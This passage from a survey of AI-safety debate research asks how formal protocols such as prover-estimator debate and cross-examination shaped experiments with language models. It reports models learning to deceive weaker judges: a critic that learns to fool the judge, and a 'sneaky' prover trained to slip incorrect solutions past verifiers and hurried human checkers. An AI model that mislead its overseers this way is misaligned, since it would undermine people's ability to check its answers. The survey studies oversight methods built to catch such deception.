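| Lang and colleagues, 2025 | labelling for a stronger model | skill | free-form | no, the supervisor learns | strong model learns more |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | four oversight games | skill | free-form | no | debate does best, with about 52% success at a gap of 400 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | contested factual claims | knowledge and prior beliefs | free-form | no | beats consultancy |
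| *Debating for Better Reasoning*, 2025 | questions about images | no image | free-form | no | beats consultancy; fails for some uneven pairs |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | code and puzzles | skill | free-form, critic may agree | no | gains for three of five pairs of models |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | science and technology | knowledge and prior beliefs | free-form | no | people up from 41.3% to 57.6%; models mixed |
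| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | maths | skill | free-form | yes | solver improves; critic learns to fool the judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | maths | skill | free-form, short critiques | yes | 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic; accuracy holds up |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | code, puzzles, proofs | skill | free-form | no, best of several attempts | a critic generally helps; a better critic adds nothing measurable |
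| Guan and Hou, 2026 | long texts | none, a larger model judges | recursive | yes | debaters no more truthful |

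## Did the formal models guide the experiments?

A formal result guided an experiment if it changed the rules the researchers chose, the result they predicted or the quantity they measured. Papers on debate experiments routinely cite the 2018 theory, but a citation shows only that the researchers knew of it. An experiment guided the theory if it changed the rules of a protocol or the assumptions of a theorem.

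Citing the formal models doesn't show that they guided an experiment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, discusses obfuscated arguments under related work, but its design is a variant of *sandwiching*, in which a weak supervisor oversees a more capable model that may be misaligned, and researchers compare the outcome with the verdict of experts. Arnesen and his co-authors hid the story from the judge to create the gap in ability, and made the debaters argue for the right answer exactly half the time to imitate misalignment. They could have made both choices without any theorem about debate.

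### Problems that came from debates between people

Experiments clearly influenced the theory. The physics debates of 2019 exposed the problem of ambiguity, and the team solved it with cross-examination, an idea that Chelsea Voss brought from theory. The proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP is therefore about a rule that the team adopted for practical reasons.

In her interview with Filan, Barnes said much of the work was deciding whether each failure could be fixed by changing the rules or was a more fundamental problem. She considered ambiguity and evasion fixable, but said obfuscated arguments were a more fundamental problem that made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

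Most later theory responds to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in the prover-estimator paper that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work", and they infer that debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious and didn't consider the result firmly established. Several years of theory thus rest on examples that a few people had reviewed informally. That is enough for a worst-case theorem, since one convincing example shows that a protocol can fail. But prover-estimator debate also rejects true arguments that are unstable, which is justified only if obfuscated arguments are common, and these examples don't establish that.

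The experiments had less influence on the 2023 protocol. Irving and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that real debaters can't play perfectly, and a theorist could have started from that objection without seeing any experimental debates.

### What the theory contributed to the 2019 rules

The 2018 model guided the experiments in this case, because the 2019 team took recursion from its proof. Debaters in free-text debates didn't narrow the dispute by themselves, so the team wrote recursion into the rules.

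Filan asked Barnes how anyone could know that a protocol was safe for powerful AI systems just because people had failed to break it in trials. Barnes didn't expect strong assurance, but hoped theory could add principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of strategies. She thought researchers could prove how the game will play out, and the remaining question would be whether human judges decide correctly when given everything the rules are supposed to provide.

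Experimenters could test the model's assumptions directly. The theorem about cross-examination, for example, assumes that a judge who sees two contradictory answers from copies of one debater will rule against that debater. Researchers could show people pairs of answers, some contradictory and some merely worded differently, and count the mistakes. The later experiments instead measured how often judges reached the right answer after a whole debate. That figure is more useful for comparing methods, but researchers can't tell from a low figure which assumption failed.

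### Tests of the formal rules with language models

Language models make the formal protocols easy to run, since a researcher can copy and reset the models and run thousands of debates. Yet published tests of these protocols are rare. In October 2026, Li and colleagues listed three experiments "inspired by theoretical debate protocols", by Michael, Khan and Kenton and their respective co-authors. In all three, the debaters argued freely about the whole answer.

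| Formal rule or claim | Closest published test with language models |
|---|---|
| Recursion on one disputed subclaim | Guan and Hou's version of prover-estimator debate |
| Cross-examination of a copy with no memory of the debate | consistency checks on single answers, outside any debate |
| Doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks one step of a full transcript | none known |
| Probabilities for subclaims | Guan and Hou |
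| Obfuscated arguments | none known; the examples come from people |
| Random noise that helps learning converge | the 2023 debates between copies of GPT-3.5 |
| One prover and a random sample of its answers | none known |

The work closest to cross-examination is on *semantic entropy*, a way of detecting made-up answers, by a group that included Sebastian Farquhar of Google DeepMind. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), the company's summary of its safety research, calls it a "maximally simple case" of cross-examination. A researcher asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. With ten answers, the entropy is zero if they all agree, one bit if they split evenly between two meanings, and about 3.3 bits if they all differ. High entropy predicts that an answer is false. This works on a model that is guessing, but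 it can't expose a model that tells the same lie every time. In a debate, the opponent would attack the errors in the repeated story.

Guan and Hou's experiment is the only one that adopts nearly all of a later protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* had proposed training a pre-trained model with prover-estimator debate, and they tried it. The theory shaped the roles, the rewards and the training schedule.

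Theory also guided the 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5, although that theory came from the study of learning in games. The researchers added random noise to the debates because their theorem required noise for efficient learning.

Doubly-efficient debate looks easy to try, but the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a different rule. One wrong step decides the debate in that protocol, whereas the judge in the experiment ruled on the final answer. This choice was reasonable because a solution with a careless step can still reach the right number, but it gave up the protocol's main advantage. Another experiment could compare the two rules on the same problems.

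Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch what recursion between models might look like. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The first debater traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library function. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number. Researchers could plant bugs in known places and check whether such debates end at the bug.

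Few people have done this, partly because of the choice of tasks. Google DeepMind's researchers note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the first experiments concentrated on QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions. They expect debate to beat ordinary human feedback when AI systems can recursively explore a large and complex space of possible outputs. One quotation often settles a question about a short story, so a recursive debate would end after the first step. Harder tasks have other problems. The same document describes a 2024 study by Rein in which language models debated code before human judges with no coding experience, with mostly negative results.

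The published record may also be misleading. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's team on this subject was putting most of its effort into as yet unpublished experiments with "various flavors of debate". Some of these may use the formal rules.

### A prediction that failed

Google DeepMind's team also used the theory to make a prediction. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote that when only the debaters can see a text, theory suggests that a judge who hears a debate should do about as well as one who can read the text, or better. In the team's experiments with untrained debaters, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), judges did significantly worse after debates than with the full text.

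The team thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and the models were poor judges. It decided to train judge models to be better stand-ins for people, then train the debaters and see whether the gap closed. The theory determined which comparison the team made, and the team chose its next experiment based on the size of the gap. A team without the theory might have been satisfied with debate beating the judge alone on the reading task.

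The theorem doesn't imply this prediction, because it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs on the last point. This makes the theory hard to refute, since researchers can blame any disappointing result on one of these assumptions. A reader of the 2024 summary complained that six years had passed between the first theoretical argument and an experiment that didn't work as expected, and thought research with quicker feedback would produce more safety. A member of the team replied that the experiments had shown what had to change for practice to match the theory, and that the theory gave strong reasons to continue. The reply is reasonable for a first attempt with untrained debaters, but it would be more convincing if the team had also said which results, after training, would persuade it to stop.

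### Interactive proofs in training

Other researchers have built interactive proofs into training without using debate. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues introduced *prover-verifier games*, in which a weak, trusted network, the verifier, tries to choose the correct answer to a question. A stronger, untrusted network, the prover, tries to persuade it of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the prover always argues for yes, it sends the most convincing message it can find even when the true answer is no, so the verifier does best by trusting only messages that a prover can't fake.

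Anil and his co-authors analysed several versions of the game, in which the players move at the same time or one after the other, and identified those with the equilibria they wanted. They then trained networks on two algorithmic tasks. The verifier learned to get reliable information from the prover, and it still did so when they froze it and searched directly for messages that would fool it. The mathematics came first and determined which game they trained, so the formal model clearly guided these experiments.

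Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models in 2024, using grade-school maths problems. They trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

1. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. A "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

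Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and his co-authors also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training a model only to reach correct answers had made its solutions harder to follow, and people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking them. The sneaky prover's success is a warning for debate too, because it shows that a model can learn to mislead people by practising on a small model. In a debate, though, an opponent would have a chance to point out the error.

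Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), place such games in one framework, in which a verifier learns to question one or more provers. They add several new protocols, compare old and new ones theoretically, and then test them in two domains. The first is a toy problem, deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. In the classic interactive proof for this problem, the verifier secretly picks one of the networks, relabels it and asks the prover which one it was. The second is checking computer code with language models. The link from formal protocols to experiments is more direct here than in most debate research, because the same people designed the protocols, compared them theoretically and trained models to use them.

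Chen and colleagues write that the research in this area closest to their own single-prover protocols is by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, who introduced *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. Because the verifier can be a fixed algorithm, a false answer is unlikely to pass however the model was trained. In prover-verifier games the verifier is itself a trained network, so researchers can measure its reliability but can't prove it. The guarantee for self-proving models covers only computations that already have an interactive proof, which excludes tasks that depend on human judgement.

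Debate research has borrowed little from this work. Theorists mention it under related work, and the debate experiments use their own designs. Kirchner's setup still resembles the 2026 experiments in which a critic attacks a solver's answer in front of a weaker judge. The main difference is that his two provers never reply to each other.

### Advice from the theorists

Brown-Cohen and colleagues end the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper by recommending that experimenters give the debaters unequal roles, have them state explicit probabilities, and train the second debater more often than the first.

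They observe that in much of the experimental work, the debaters differed only in who spoke first. They suggest having one debater propose a solution and support it with evidence, while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Alice always defended the first of two answers and Bob the second, under matching instructions. Carro and colleagues also assigned each debater a statement and told both that they couldn't concede. With assigned sides, one debater has to defend a falsehood in every debate. This is a good way to find out how often lies succeed, but it prevents debaters from agreeing when the other side is right, as an honest estimator would.

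In the mathematics experiments of 2026, a solver proposes an answer and a critic examines it. This fits the advice, but the advice may not have been the cause. A maths problem, unlike a multiple-choice question, doesn't come with two answers to assign to debaters, so researchers who moved to such problems would probably have used a solver and a critic anyway.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate a model's probabilities. Researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability it gives to "true" as the next word. They could do this for both debaters at each step of an argument and compare the probabilities.

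Sampling answers can measure Bob's doubt only when it is large. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and Bob's model should express doubt about each of them 10 per cent of the time. If he samples ten answers about a subclaim, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them expresses any doubt. After the next split the rate should be 1 per cent, and he needs about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any doubt. Probabilities read from the model can be as small as necessary, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for claims this deep in an argument. The free-form experiments avoided the issue by not asking debaters for probabilities. Guan and Hou did ask, and their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid one.

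Alice moves first in the theorem, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, to give him time to adapt to her. Guan and Hou updated Bob five times for each update to Alice. Arnesen and his co-authors used self-play, which makes this impossible if one model plays both sides, because every update changes both players.

### A newer protocol that needs less training

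Three months after that version of the paper, Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a protocol for which most of this advice is unnecessary. It handles the same stable arguments:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Her answers must add up to her conclusion.
2. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once.
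3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
4. After a fixed number of splits, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a false one by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the assumption, a single false answer could have reversed the result, and she would have lost in step 2.

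If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a one in 64 chance of ending at a false claim after three levels of splitting. Running 293 debates therefore gives a 99 per cent chance of catching her at least once. A person judges 293 claims instead of the 970,299 at the bottom of the full argument. If Alice is honest and has a stable argument, she wins every debate.

Honesty is now a *dominant strategy* for each player, meaning it is best whatever the other one does. Li and colleagues write that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice than training for one with a leader and a follower. They report no experiment, but the claim is plausible because Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice. For a simple rule such as a majority, a short program could play his part. He also doesn't have to estimate probabilities for the subclaims, so only the advice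 about unequal roles still applies.

The protocol has a weakness that an experiment could measure. A dishonest Alice who is skilled enough loses only one debate in 64. If the human judge makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, honest Alice wins 95 per cent of her debates and dishonest Alice wins about 93.6 per cent. Training would have to rely on this difference of 1.4 percentage points, and researchers would need about 2,000 debates of each kind to detect it with confidence. Repeating each debate many times before giving a reward would make the difference larger but would require more human judgements.

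Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. With this kind of three-level argument, any judge who is right at least 90 per cent of the time needs at least 52 human judgements, even with an honest Bob to help. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they think a weaker assumption might help. Experiments could suggest one, for example by showing how people's verdicts on related claims depend on each other. That would be a new role for experiments in this field, which so far have mostly given theorists examples of failure.

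### Weighing the influence

The theory arguably led the experiments. The 2018 paper proposed debate and its zero-sum rules and argued for them with complexity theory, and the 2019 rules took recursion from the proof. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a prediction from the theory and, when the results disappointed, cited the theory as a reason to continue. The safety case sketch then used a specific protocol to plan a whole training programme. On this account, the experiments lagged because language models have only recently become good enough to debate, which is true of the early years but explains little about 2025 and 2026.

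The evidence that the experiments developed separately from the theory is at least as strong. Most experiments used free-form debate with a fixed number of turns, and many of them assigned the sides. Nobody seems to have tried doubly-efficient debate with language models in the three years after its publication. The discoveries that mattered most in training don't appear in the theorems either. Kenton and colleagues learned by trial that they had to limit the length of critiques because their judge preferred long ones, a preference that judges in the theorems don't have. Practitioners have also arrived at similar ideas independently. Li and colleagues mention that Shao and others (2025) used large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

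Lechner and colleagues offer a reason for the gap. People can't compute the right answers to the hardest questions, so they need a way to teach a model to compute them and a way to check that it does. Debate theorems deal mainly with checking, and Lechner and colleagues argue that research on oversight should focus on learning. Most of the problems in the 2026 training experiments were problems of learning, such as a critic that attacked every solution.

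The record suggests that theorists and experimenters did exchange ideas, but that few people were involved. Irving wrote the 2018 theory and took part in the first experiment and the 2019 debates, then worked on the protocols of 2023 and 2025 and on the safety case. Barnes and Christiano both ran debates and proved the result about NEXP. Brown-Cohen co-wrote every new protocol paper in that line of work since 2023, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Experiments by other groups, such as those on reading comprehension, show fewer signs of the theory's influence in their designs. The UK AI Security Institute has connected theory and experiment mostly in principle. It funds theoretical work and insists that a useful theorem must hold when human judgement is a black box, which has guided theorists more than experimenters.

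Shared authorship shows only that influence was possible, and there is little published evidence of it, even at Google DeepMind. In 2024 Shah, Farquhar and Dragan hoped to find a protocol in which an honest debater's work depends on the length of an argument that an AI system could judge, rather than the longer argument that people would need. They expected success to influence which protocols the team tested. Prover-estimator debate, published the next year, largely addressed that problem. But the debate training that the company's researchers published in August 2026 used a solver, a critic and short free-form critiques, without subclaims or an estimator. Commenting on the announcement of prover-estimator debate, Barnes said she was more excited about experiments that make debate work in practice than about pure theory, and she saw promise in work that mixes the two.
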